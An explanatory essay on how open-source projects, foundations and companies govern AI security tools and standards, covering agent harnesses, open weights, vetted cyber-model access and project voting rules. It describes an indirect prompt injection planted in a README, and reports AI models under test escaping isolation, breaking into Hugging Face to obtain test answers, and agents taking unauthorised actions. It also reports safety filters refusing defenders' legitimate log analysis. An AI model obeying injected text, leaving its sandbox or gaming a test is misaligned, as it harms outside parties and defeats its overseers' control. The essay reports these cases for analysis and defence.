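# Community governance of AI security through open-source projects, and who controls the resulting standards

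## What is being governed, and what control means

In community governance of AI security, companies, non-profit foundations and volunteers work together in open-source projects to build and run the software that protects AI systems, and to develop and manage the rules for using it. AI security means protecting AI systems from attack and misuse, and protecting other systems from attacks by people using AI or by AI systems themselves. Software is open source when its licence lets anyone read, use, change and redistribute the code. People disagree about how much control this gives the public, since a company can publish all its code and still decide alone what goes into the next release.

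NIST, the US government's standards agency, divides the subject slightly differently. Its draft Cyber AI Profile of December 2025 covers three overlapping areas: securing AI systems, using AI to defend networks, and resisting attackers who use AI. Open-source projects work on all three, and what they supply is easiest to see inside an agent.

### One agent, taken apart

An AI agent is a language model plus software that lets it act. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) calls this software "scaffolding", while most developers call it a harness. It gives the model tools, permissions, memory and logs.

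OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is a convenient example because outsiders can read its harness. OpenAI released it under the open-source Apache 2 licence. *openai/codex* (Willison, 2025) pointed out that this was more than Anthropic had done at the time for its competing agent, Claude Code. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), by an OpenAI engineer, describes how the harness works. When a user asks Codex to add a diagram to a project's README, the file that explains what the project is, the harness first assembles a much longer text. This text lists the tools the model may call, the folders it may write to, whether it may reach the network and when it must ask the user's permission. The user's sentence comes last. The harness sends all this to the model, which normally runs on OpenAI's servers, and the model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as a command that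 prints the README. The harness runs the command on the user's machine, adds the output to the text and sends it all back. This can go on for hundreds of rounds before the model returns a plain message and the turn ends.

Suppose a stranger has slipped a line into the README telling any AI that reads it to upload the user's passwords. The model receives that line in the same stream of text as the user's request and may follow it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The permission rules may stop the upload if they require the harness to ask the user before running the command. The sandbox, a walled-off environment where commands run without access to the rest of the machine or the network, may also stop it. If both fail, the log still records which command ran. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the command tool that comes with Codex. Users can add other tools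 through MCP, a common protocol for plugging tools into agents, but those tools have to enforce their own limits.

NIST's request for information groups prompt injection with poisoned training data, since in both cases an attacker feeds the model bad text. It also covers models with deliberately planted backdoors, and models that pursue the wrong goal even though nobody has tampered with them. In that last case there is no attacker, and the agent itself is the threat to other people's systems.

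### What open-source projects supply

Nearly every part of this machinery now has an open-source version. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* (August 2026) lists dozens of tools from members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry coalition. Some are scanners, which test a model by attacking it before its release. NVIDIA's Garak probes for data leaks, prompt injections and jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards), and Microsoft's PyRIT automates similar attacks. NVIDIA's OpenShell is a sandbox that applies security policy at the system level, out of the agent's reach, so that an agent under an attacker's influence cannot loosen its own rules. Amazon's Cedar is a language for writing down what an agent may do in a form that software can check. Uber has released key components of the system it uses to monitor more than 200,000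 agent sessions a day.

The alliance's launch post, NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, mentions identity systems and safe file formats. SPIFFE and SPIRE give each agent or service a cryptographic identity, so that another system can check what is calling it before it answers. Safe file formats protect people who download models. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are shared as a file, and for years developers used a format that could also carry executable code, so opening a stranger's model could run that code. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, built Safetensors, a format that prevents this, and has offered it to the PyTorch Foundation, a non-profit home for machine-learning software.

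Some of the shared work consists of rules rather than code. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation, which hosts the alliance, asked for comments on a scheme for reporting AI security incidents, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members wrote the first draft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The draft would give members 72 hours to tell customers about a credible data exposure and four business days to report an incident to the exchange, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Researchers outside the vendors have built their own scheme, FLARE-AI, which MIT AI Risk's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* presents as a working demo.

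Nearly all the tools on NVIDIA's lists started inside a company. The lists are a vendor's advertising, so they prove nothing about how well the tools work, but they are better evidence of where the tools come from.

### Open source and open weights

The August catalogue also includes Shieldstral, a model from the French company Mistral that flags unsafe content. It carries an Apache 2.0 licence, as the Codex harness does, but the harness is open source, while Shieldstral is open weights, meaning that outsiders can download and run the trained model, often without the data or code that produced it. Anyone who downloads the harness gets the source code that OpenAI's programmers wrote, and can find the lines that determine when Codex asks for permission. The Shieldstral download is a very long list of numbers. Users can run the model and train it further, but they can't tell from reading the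 numbers why it flags one picture and passes another. A closed model stays with its developer, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's service.

The G7's *Vision on AI Openness Opportunities and Shared Language* (2026) refines this into four tiers. The top tier covers models whose developers release everything, including training data, under an open-source licence. The second, "Open Source AI", lets developers describe rather than release data that they cannot legally or technically share. "Open Weights AI" requires only the weights and the code to run them. "Weights Available AI" provides the same but with restrictions, such as a ban on commercial use, though people informally call these models open weights too. Few models reach the top two tiers. When the analyst firm RedMonk sorted 68 models for *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, 28 were closed, 20 were open weights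 and 20 were weights available. RedMonk left out fully open models such as OLMo and Pythia because they were not competitive with the rest.

Whether a model can be open source without its training data has been disputed since 2024, when the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the definition of open source, published a separate definition for AI. Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, called the new definition terrible because it lets training data stay secret. He argued that the data is the source code, since it is how a model gets programmed. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* rejects the comparison, arguing that researchers who modify a trained model do not necessarily go back to its data. It adds that requiring all of the data would shut open source out of fields like medicine, where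 the law often forbids sharing it.

The two sides are partly talking about different activities. Weights and training code help a lot in changing a model, but someone checking it for a backdoor also needs to know what data it was trained on. Even the Open Source Initiative acknowledges that training data is important for studying a model. In 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote in *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source Software* that people who get weights and training code without the data have "only a limited ability to understand, verify, or mitigate any vulnerabilities". For security purposes, Schneier seems to have the stronger argument.

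### De facto and formal standards

A standard can be formally adopted or arise de facto. The American National Standards Institute adopted a written specification for the programming language C under its published procedure, and anyone who builds a C compiler can check it against that text. Python became a de facto standard. Programmers follow what its developers release because so much other software already depends on it.

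*Securing the Open Frontier* (Neaher, 2025), a study for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, describes two kinds of standards in open-source security. De facto standards grow out of habits that work for most people. Formal standards come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), where working groups of volunteer experts weigh proposals. Both kinds are voluntary, and standards bodies sometimes adopt de facto standards. Many of these bodies charge for a licence to use the text of their standards, which is a barrier to using them.

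Outsiders can at least try to join the procedure that sets a formal standard, but whoever makes the thing that everyone copies tends to control a de facto standard. Codex is a small-scale example. Its harness works with any server that implements OpenAI's Responses API, the interface through which programs send requests to OpenAI's models. A rival who wants to serve Codex users therefore has to copy an interface that OpenAI designed and can revise.

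### Five powers

The public controls a piece of security software to the extent that people outside the vendors can inspect it, run it, change it, decide what becomes the official version or the standard, and switch to an alternative.

An open licence gives people the power to inspect, run and change software. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) requires the program to come with source code in the form a programmer would choose to edit. The licence must allow modified versions and may not exclude any person, group or field of use, so a bank, a competitor and a foreign ministry get the same rights as a hobbyist.

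These rights can be hard to use in practice, because reading code takes skill and time, and running a large model takes expensive hardware. Even according to the annotations, the "mere ability to read source" does not produce independent review. Open software can also carry data that nobody outside the vendor can read. When an OpenAI model works through a problem, Codex receives a summary of the reasoning along with an encrypted version that only OpenAI's server can decrypt. A user can therefore read all the harness code and still be unable to see in full why the model asked to run a particular command.

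No clause of the definition covers the power to make decisions for a project. Suppose a developer thinks that Codex should ask permission before every command, and rewrites it to do so. The licence lets her use and publish her version. But the project's maintainers, who have the right to accept changes and publish releases, decide whether her change reaches everyone who installs Codex in the ordinary way, and OpenAI runs the project. The definition also allows a licence to require that altered versions carry a different name or version number. This is reasonable because users ought to know whose software they are running and authors have reputations to protect, but it also means that the original project keeps the name and whatever trust it has earned. Each project's own rules determine who can become a maintainer and who can overrule one.

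A developer who loses the argument can still fork the project, which means copying it and developing the copy separately. The Open Source Initiative treats this right as nearly the whole point of open source, and maintainers have some reason to listen to contributors who can leave. But whoever runs the fork has to find and fix its flaws, carry over each security fix from the original, and persuade users to trust an unfamiliar name. Switching to another model has drawbacks too. Codex users can point the harness at a different provider, but when a conversation grows too long, OpenAI's server condenses it into a shorter record that is partly encrypted. Another provider can't decrypt that part, so a user who switches in the middle of a long task would probably lose some of the agent's memory.

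### Who the public is

"The public" covers groups with quite different uses for these powers. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* lists the stakeholders the Open Source Initiative identified while drafting it: people who build systems, people who write licences, regulators, licensees who want to study or modify a system, and end users. Most end users will never read the code, so the powers to run and to leave matter most to them. Independent developers can inspect and change the code but usually lack a say over the official version. A small firm can run the same scanner as a large bank but can rarely afford to maintain a fork. Governments can legislate and can make a tool or standard a condition of their contracts, but within a project, a ministry's proposed change needs a maintainer's approval like anyone else's.

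The list leaves out people who use none of this software but can still be harmed by it. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026), an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 cases that four AI developers disclosed between July and October 2026 in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or testing. About half reached an outside party, including the Australian government's Medicare portal. The executive, who has security services to sell, puts the true number at over 80, but that personal tally is harder to check. Someone whose records are held in such a portal has never chosen an agent or accepted a licence, and the right to read a harness's code does little for them. They would need a say in the rules, most likely through a government. NIST asked in its request for information how to manage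 agents' dealings with "humans who are not using the AI agent system directly", but addressed the question mainly to developers, deployers and security researchers.

### The main bodies

The Linux Foundation is a non-profit, funded largely by member companies, that gives open-source projects a legal and financial home. Its Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) works on the security of open-source software in general. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit whose volunteers publish widely used lists of the worst security risks, including risks in AI applications. OASIS Open is a consortium that adopts formal standards and hosts the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), where technology companies write shared security guidance. NIST publishes voluntary guidelines and, through its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), encourages both industry standards and open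 protocols for agents. Its AI centre was called CAISI early in 2026 but appears as CAISSI in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, from October.

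## The case for community defence, and the objections to it

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and the companies that want AI defences built in the open have cited the break-in ever since. OpenAI (2026) explained that it was measuring how well some of its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. It had reduced the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work, to find the limit of their skill. The test was meant to run in isolation, but the models found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its production systems to get them. Along the way, they also got into accounts on four other online services.

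Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with its public models. Its staff then had to reconstruct the intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 actions. They first tried leading closed models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face's later technical report named the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

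The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. By their estimate, the work took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials recorded in the log inside the company, which using a hosted model would not have done. Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. It added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

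### The alliance's argument

US officials were then considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, a group of technology companies published an open letter, organised by Microsoft, against restricting open weights. It had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), accepts that developers lose control of a model's weights once they release them, and that modified copies are hard to trace. It argues that closed models also carry risks because they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

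Three days later NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which moved to the Linux Foundation in September. Help Net Security's *Tech giants form alliance to put open AI in cyber defenders' hands* counts 27 founders, while the launch-day list in the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) has 37 names. NVIDIA has since added to its own page, which by late October listed more than 100 companies, all as "inaugural partners".

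The case that NVIDIA made at the launch comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Defenders must be able to inspect, adapt and run their own tools, or they cannot respond fast enough in an attack.
2. Many defenders examining a system will find more of its flaws than a few will.
3. With several suppliers, there is no single point of failure.

NVIDIA concludes that defenders need open models, harnesses and tools alongside closed ones, and that governments should treat open models as defensive assets and avoid blanket restrictions on them.

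This conclusion covers both open-source security tools and open model weights, but an argument for the tools does not automatically extend to the weights. Hardly anyone objects to an open-source scanner or sandbox, and OpenAI publishes the harness of its own coding agent. The dispute is about releasing the weights of models that are good at hacking.

The main developers of closed models stayed out of the alliance. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google signed the letter over the weekend after it appeared. Anthropic did not sign and published its own position. In October, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were still missing from the alliance's member list, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026), although OpenAI and Anthropic have joined SAFE and Akrites, two related efforts at the Linux Foundation. Asked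 whether the alliance was only symbolic, NVIDIA's head of cybersecurity policy, Mark Weatherford, conceded that its success depends on what the members do. On OpenAI's absence, he said only that a number of big companies had not signed and that the Linux Foundation was still vetting hundreds of applicants.

Partners take on no binding obligations, according to Bluewin's *Nvidia and Tech Giants Form AI Security Alliance*, so commercial interest is a more likely reason for staying away than the burden of membership. OpenAI and Anthropic make money by selling access to models that only they hold, while NVIDIA sells chips to anyone who trains or runs a model, so it benefits from every additional model. These interests don't refute anyone's argument, but they make it unwise to treat signatures as evidence. Some security professionals were sceptical for other reasons. In Infosecurity Magazine's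 *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, John Strand, who owns a security firm, suggested that many such initiatives are trying to set industry standards before governments legislate. Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at Exabeam, wanted the big model developers to take part and agreed rules on who is liable when an agent exceeds its instructions.

### What one incident can prove

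The break-in is good evidence that defenders need tools they can run themselves, though weaker evidence than some of the alliance's members have suggested. The Linux Foundation told policymakers that Hugging Face could analyse the attack and fix the problem "only because of their access to open models". In its own account, Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 with analysing the log, but describes the steps that ended the intrusion, such as closing the flaw, rebuilding machines and replacing credentials, as work by its teams, without mentioning the model. It also expected that the analysis would take days without AI, which would have been a harmful delay during an attack but would not have left it unable to respond.

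Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, so the refusals were not isolated. In OpenAI's internal test of advanced security requests, such as getting past a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine, its standard model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5 per cent of them. These tasks resemble an attack more than a log analysis does, so we can't use the figure to estimate how often Hugging Face's requests would have failed. But it shows how much a developer's filters can restrict work that professional defenders sometimes have to do.

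It is unclear from the incident whether defenders need open-weight models. A closed model that recognised Hugging Face as a legitimate defender could have read the same log. But the credentials would have left Hugging Face's own systems, and for a hospital or a ministry that may matter more than the refusals.

Both sides can also cite the attack itself as evidence. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, replying to Anthropic, pointed out that the break-in did not involve open weights. The models belonged to a closed developer with a large security team, and keeping the weights secret did not protect Hugging Face. This is a fair objection to treating closed models as safe by default. But OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do the same to it permanently. The incident therefore also illustrates what critics of open weights fear.

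### Giving the strongest models to vetted defenders

OpenAI and Anthropic address the refusal problem by checking who is asking. When OpenAI started its programme, it explained that a request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from the code's owner or from a thief, and that it is difficult to tell the two apart. An AI developer that knows the user's identity can refuse fewer requests.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access as of May. GPT-5.5 refused ordinary users who asked for a working demonstration of a published flaw. Verified defenders could get the demonstration, and help analysing malware and checking patches, but the model still refused to try the demonstration on a live system. A smaller group, subject to stronger checks, could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which would also try it on live systems for authorised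 testing. OpenAI still blocked requests such as stealing credentials or attacking other people's systems.

In April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic did not release to the public, to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. It expected models with similar skills to spread soon to people who might misuse them, and wanted defenders to fix what they could first. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the project was extended in June to about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements. Since October, Anthropic has run a wider scheme with three tiers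 of access, for which security professionals can apply.

The results are the best argument for this approach. Within about six weeks, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. In November, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers and reported that its researchers had already used the model to find 81 serious new flaws in the Firefox browser. No open project has published results on this scale so far.

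But the vendor decides who counts as a defender, and a defender who has not applied in advance gets the same refusals as any other user. Hugging Face joined OpenAI's programme only after the break-in. Admission may not be enough either. In OpenAI's August test, Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of vetted access, raised the share of advanced requests that GPT-5.6 Sol completed from 1.5 to 2.0 per cent, while the special model in the highest tier completed 95.0 per cent. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that some researchers feel the lower tier leaves them worse equipped than attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

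Vetting also exposes the defenders' work to the vendor. When OpenAI opened an earlier model to users in its top tier, it required them to let it keep records of what they did. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* noted that OpenAI would then see which systems researchers were probing and which flaws they were studying. Anyone who stole the records would learn about flaws that nobody had fixed yet.

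The two camps overlap. NVIDIA, Microsoft, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and the Linux Foundation belong to the alliance and were also launch partners of Glasswing. A large company can have both, so the choice matters much more to a small firm or a volunteer maintainer, who may have neither a place in a vetted programme nor the hardware to run a large open model. Anthropic itself suggested in April that an independent body, with members from government and industry, might be the right long-term home for such work, which would take at least some of the decisions away from the vendor.

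### Do many eyes find more flaws?

The claim that many defenders find more flaws than a few is much older than AI security. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999), the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and named this Linus's law after the creator of Linux. Researchers have since tested the claim on real software, with mixed results.

In *Secure Open Source Collaboration*, Meneely and Williams (2009) compared the known security flaws in a version of the Linux kernel with records of who had changed each file. Files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to contain a flaw as files changed by fewer. But developers who edit code can introduce flaws as well as notice them. Meneely and colleagues (2014) tested Raymond's claim more directly by studying reviewers in *An Empirical Investigation of Socio-technical Code Review Metrics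 and Security Vulnerabilities*. They analysed about 159,000 code reviews from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, and 667 flaws that the reviews had missed. Files with more reviewers were again more likely to be vulnerable, even after allowing for file size. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously worked on fixing security flaws.

The studies undermine the idea that a large number of reviewers is in itself a sign of safety. They don't show that reviewers cause flaws, because difficult and important code probably attracts more reviewers, and it also has more to go wrong.

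Two other studies give Raymond's claim more support. Edmundson and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to examine the same small web application. None of them found all the known flaws, but different developers found different ones, so a group did better than any one member. Maillart and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, a study of 35 programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Each researcher could be expected to find only a limited number in a given programme, so the programme needed new researchers to find more. In both studies, however, people were paid to look for flaws, and publishing code allows this kind of scrutiny but doesn't ensure that it happens.

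Anthropic's results from 2026 show the same thing on a larger scale. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, on a line that automated tests had run five million times. Both projects are open source, so anyone could have looked for the flaws. But public code also let Anthropic scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whereas the owner of a closed product would have had to run the scan. Openness helped Anthropic find the flaws, but the company also needed a closed model and a great deal of computing power.

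Fixing flaws has also become harder than finding them. In its first update on the project, Anthropic estimated that by 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. Many of the reports were recent, and some fixes may have gone uncounted. But maintainers were also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) put the June totals for flaws of every severity at 1,596 reported and 97 fixed. More people looking for flaws would have made the backlog longer. These projects need people who can write and check repairs, and a maintainer must still approve each one. OpenAI seems to have recognised this, since it sent proposed patches with the 304 critical findings it reported to Linux maintainers in November.

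Raymond's law also applies less well to models than to code, because reviewers cannot read weights as they read code. The signatories of the July letter argue that open-source software proved transparency more secure than obscurity, and that the same may hold for AI. But what evidence there is for many eyes supports open harnesses and scanners much better than it supports open weights.

### Several suppliers

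Relying on one closed model is risky, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026. The US government placed an export restriction on two of the company's models based on users' nationality. Anthropic could not practically enforce such a rule on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide, as The Next Web reported. No technical fault or commercial decision was involved, but defenders who had built their work around the models lost access to them, including those in countries with no part in the dispute.

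Nobody can switch off a downloaded model in this way. Critics of open weights worry that a developer can never withdraw them, but that same permanence makes an open-weight model a dependable backup. I find no way for a developer to offer such a backup and keep the ability to withdraw it.

Open weights do not guarantee a variety of suppliers, though. CAISI (2026), NIST's AI centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. If the US government had banned it, an American company in Hugging Face's position would probably have had to use a weaker one. Copies the company had already downloaded would still have run, but using them would have been illegal. The premise holds best for an organisation that keeps several models from different developers ready for use, which takes money and staff time.

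### Safeguards that anyone can remove

The main objection to open weights is that their safeguards are optional for whoever runs them. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, filter requests and ban users. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that these measures all require control over access to the model, which a developer gives up by publishing the weights. The main remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse certain requests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, the model that helped Hugging Face's investigators, would also help to develop exploits even with its safeguards in place, and noted that people who host such a model themselves can get round its safeguards. Within days of the model's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could use it, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates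 AI hacking threat* (2026).

NVIDIA concedes the risk but replies that secrecy doesn't remove it, because determined attackers will find or exploit powerful AI anyway. It proposes pairing openness with strong safeguards, clear rules against misuse, and rapid repair of flaws. Safeguards are a weak answer to the objection, because users can remove them from a model they have downloaded. Rapid repair is a better answer because it protects people whatever the attacker is using, but open-source maintainers were struggling to deliver it in May and June.

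Anthropic set out its disagreement with the letter in a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 27 July. Amodei denied ever seeking a ban on open weights and called models without dangerous abilities a public good. He agreed with much of the letter, including what it said about competition and customers' control, but disputed its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely and gave the example of biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone make a dangerous virus while a defence would take years. Anthropic wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with release depending on the results.

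For software the balance is harder to judge, and it depends a good deal on time. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's hacking skills as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about four months earlier, in February. Restricting a closed model therefore gives defenders a head start of a few months over people who rely on open ones. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and users then have to install the patch. A few months is therefore useful if defenders use the time, but it isn't permanent protection. Anthropic made a related point when the government restricted Anthropic's models in June, objecting that other companies' models offered the same capability.

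Z.ai has tried something in between. In August it held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for about two weeks of safety checks, and shared the model first with selected partners. Reuters' Baptista and Chen quoted Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as the reason for delaying open weights. Z.ai also said it would keep the most sensitive security functions for verified users. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. Two weeks is about the time it takes to patch one serious flaw. A staged release with a longer wait could help defenders much more, and Anthropic's proposed tests could be run during that time.

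### Who can make a model at all

Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) raise a different objection in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. They focus more on whether openness moves any power away from large companies than on whether open models are dangerous. They grant that openness lets people examine, reuse and build on AI systems. But making a large model takes data, human labour, software frameworks and enormous computing power. A few companies hold most of these, and publishing a finished model doesn't change that. Openness can even strengthen the companies that practise it. Meta created PyTorch and Google created TensorFlow, the free frameworks in which developers build most models. Developers who learn these frameworks produce work that fits easily into the two companies' products.

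Amodei's statement unexpectedly supports them. Asked, in effect, how to keep dangerous AI from authoritarian states, Anthropic's chief executive recommended controlling chip sales, which he called the most efficient and direct method. He said little about model licences. If governments can decide who builds powerful models by deciding who gets chips, then much of the control comes from computing power. NVIDIA, which founded the alliance, makes the chips and has since moved to buy Hugging Face.

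The companies that signed the letter partly accept the point. They ask governments to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, and to pay for shared datasets and testing tools. These measures would give more people the means to make models as well as access to the models themselves, but they depend on public money that the signatories do not control.

Still, Widder, Whittaker and West's argument is consistent with what happened in July. When the closed alternatives failed, Hugging Face needed a model it could run without anyone's permission, and Z.ai's open-weight model met that need. But Hugging Face had no say in how Z.ai trained that model or whether Z.ai would publish the next one.

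## Who decides inside an open-source security project

Hugging Face could download Z.ai's model but had no way to propose a change to it. Open-source security projects usually do let strangers propose changes. Several people have to approve a proposal before it reaches the version everyone installs, and each project's rules determine who those people are and how they are chosen.

### One change, from proposal to release

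Security Insights, a small OpenSSF project, maintains a file format that software projects use to describe their own security, including where to report flaws. Suppose a developer whom nobody at Security Insights knows wants to add a field showing whether a software project accepts flaw reports written by AI. OpenSSF's *Security Insights Project Governance* sets out the steps she would have to follow.

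She writes up the idea on the project's template. Maintainers can open their own proposals for discussion at any time, but hers needs a maintainer to sponsor it first. If none does, the proposal doesn't proceed, and the rules don't entitle her to an explanation. It must also fit the project's principles, which favour simplicity, stability and caution about new entries. These make sense for a format that other software has to read, but they give a maintainer grounds to oppose almost any addition.

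Discussion of a proposal lasts at most 30 days. The proposal passes at the end if a majority of the maintainers' votes favour it, with a minimum of two, or earlier if more than half of all active maintainers support it. A change to the format also needs support from maintainers at two or more organisations. A company that employed four of seven maintainers could therefore block a format change on its own but could not pass one.

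Someone then writes the change as a pull request, a proposed edit that others can comment on line by line before it becomes part of the project. At least one maintainer has to approve the edit, while other reviewers can only argue for or against it. The project's general rules require nothing more for a small correction.

The developer must also sign off her work. Companies that join OpenSSF sign its *Participation Agreement*, which contains the foundation's charter. Under the charter, signing off code commits the contributor, and her employer if she has one, to the project's licence. An employer that doesn't want its staff to give code away can therefore stop a change before any maintainer sees it.

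Some projects send large changes to a technical steering committee. The seL4 Foundation, which looks after a small operating-system kernel built for high-security systems, lets anyone submit a formal proposal, which its committee approves, postpones or rejects. The foundation advises newcomers to discuss their idea first, because existing developers who support it can help with the rest of the process.

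An accepted change reaches users only when someone publishes a release. For many projects, this means uploading a package to a registry such as npm, from which other developers download it. Whoever holds the project's password or release key can leave the change out or publish code that no reviewer has approved. In 2025, attackers took over maintainers' accounts and put malicious code into packages with billions of weekly downloads, according to OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Several registries, including npm, now offer "trusted publishing", which lets them accept a release straight from a project's build system without a stored password. This is safer, but it gives control of releases to whoever can edit the build instructions, who are usually maintainers too.

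The project's funders and the owner of its name have no vote on the new field, but they can limit what happens to it. The Linux Foundation holds the trademarks of OpenSSF's projects, so a developer who publishes her own version after a rejection may have to give it another name. Funders matter more when a change is expensive. Rewriting the tools that read the file might require a grant, although adding one field does not. In 2025 OpenSSF's technical council awarded $663,248 to 14 proposals for work such as security audits, technical writing and development, up from $100,000 for five proposals in 2024.

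### Earning a vote

Outsiders can eventually become decision-makers in Security Insights. After six months of steady contributions, they may nominate themselves as maintainers. Two existing maintainers can also nominate a contributor, but they must come from different organisations if more than two organisations have maintainers in the project. The existing maintainers then vote. Changing the governance rules requires approval from 66 per cent of all active maintainers, so a newcomer who wants different rules must convince most of the existing maintainers, who benefit from the present ones.

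OWASP's GenAI Security Project, which publishes a list of the top ten risks in AI applications, also expects people to earn authority. Under OWASP's *Project Governance*, any community member can make a proposal, and it passes if nobody objects during a waiting period of at least 72 hours. At Security Insights, by contrast, a proposal that gets no response is not adopted. OWASP's rule, called lazy consensus, helps newcomers whose ideas are good but not exciting. It also favours people who follow the project's Slack channel closely, because a volunteer who checks it once a week may miss the chance to object.

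Disputes go first to the person leading the work in question, then to the core team, and finally to the board of directors. Everyone can give an opinion, but only those leaders, the core team and the board have binding votes. A volunteer can gain a binding vote by proposing a new initiative. The proposal needs goals, a roadmap and enough people to do the work. OWASP also asks for a version that costs nothing, so a volunteer with helpers doesn't need a sponsor. If the core team and the board approve the proposal, the proposer normally leads the initiative and joins the core team. None of this requires a membership fee or a job at a particular company.

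Participation is open, but ordinary contributors don't elect the leaders. Sitting directors and core team members elect the board, and the board appoints people to the core team's other roles. The board can also rewrite the rules at any time without anyone else's consent, while changes that other people suggest need the core team's review and the board's approval. The current leaders therefore decide what counts as merit at OWASP. They may judge it well, but contributors who disagree cannot vote them out.

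Debian's developers elect their project leader. Volunteers have built Debian, a version of Linux, since 1993, at first under the informal authority of its founder. Siobhán O'Mahony and Fabrizio Ferraro studied how the project developed formal rules in *The Emergence of Governance in an Open Source Community* (2007). They found that members accepted formal authority but limited it with democratic checks, including regular elections for leader, which let them try out different ideas of what a leader was for. Members valued technical skill most early on, but gradually gave more weight to building the organisation.

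Debian's history suggests that a project can have leaders who are both strong and accountable. Developing its rules took years, and the people who wrote them were already established in the project. An AI security project that starts with dozens of companies has to settle its rules much faster and with less shared experience. Even Debian gives votes only to the developers it has admitted, so people who only run the software have no say.

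### Open work under a paid board

OpenSSF keeps money and technical work partly separate. Anyone can take part in the technical projects, whether or not their employer is a member. A nine-person technical advisory council oversees these projects, and active contributors elect six of its members. The governing board, which controls the budget, appoints the other three.

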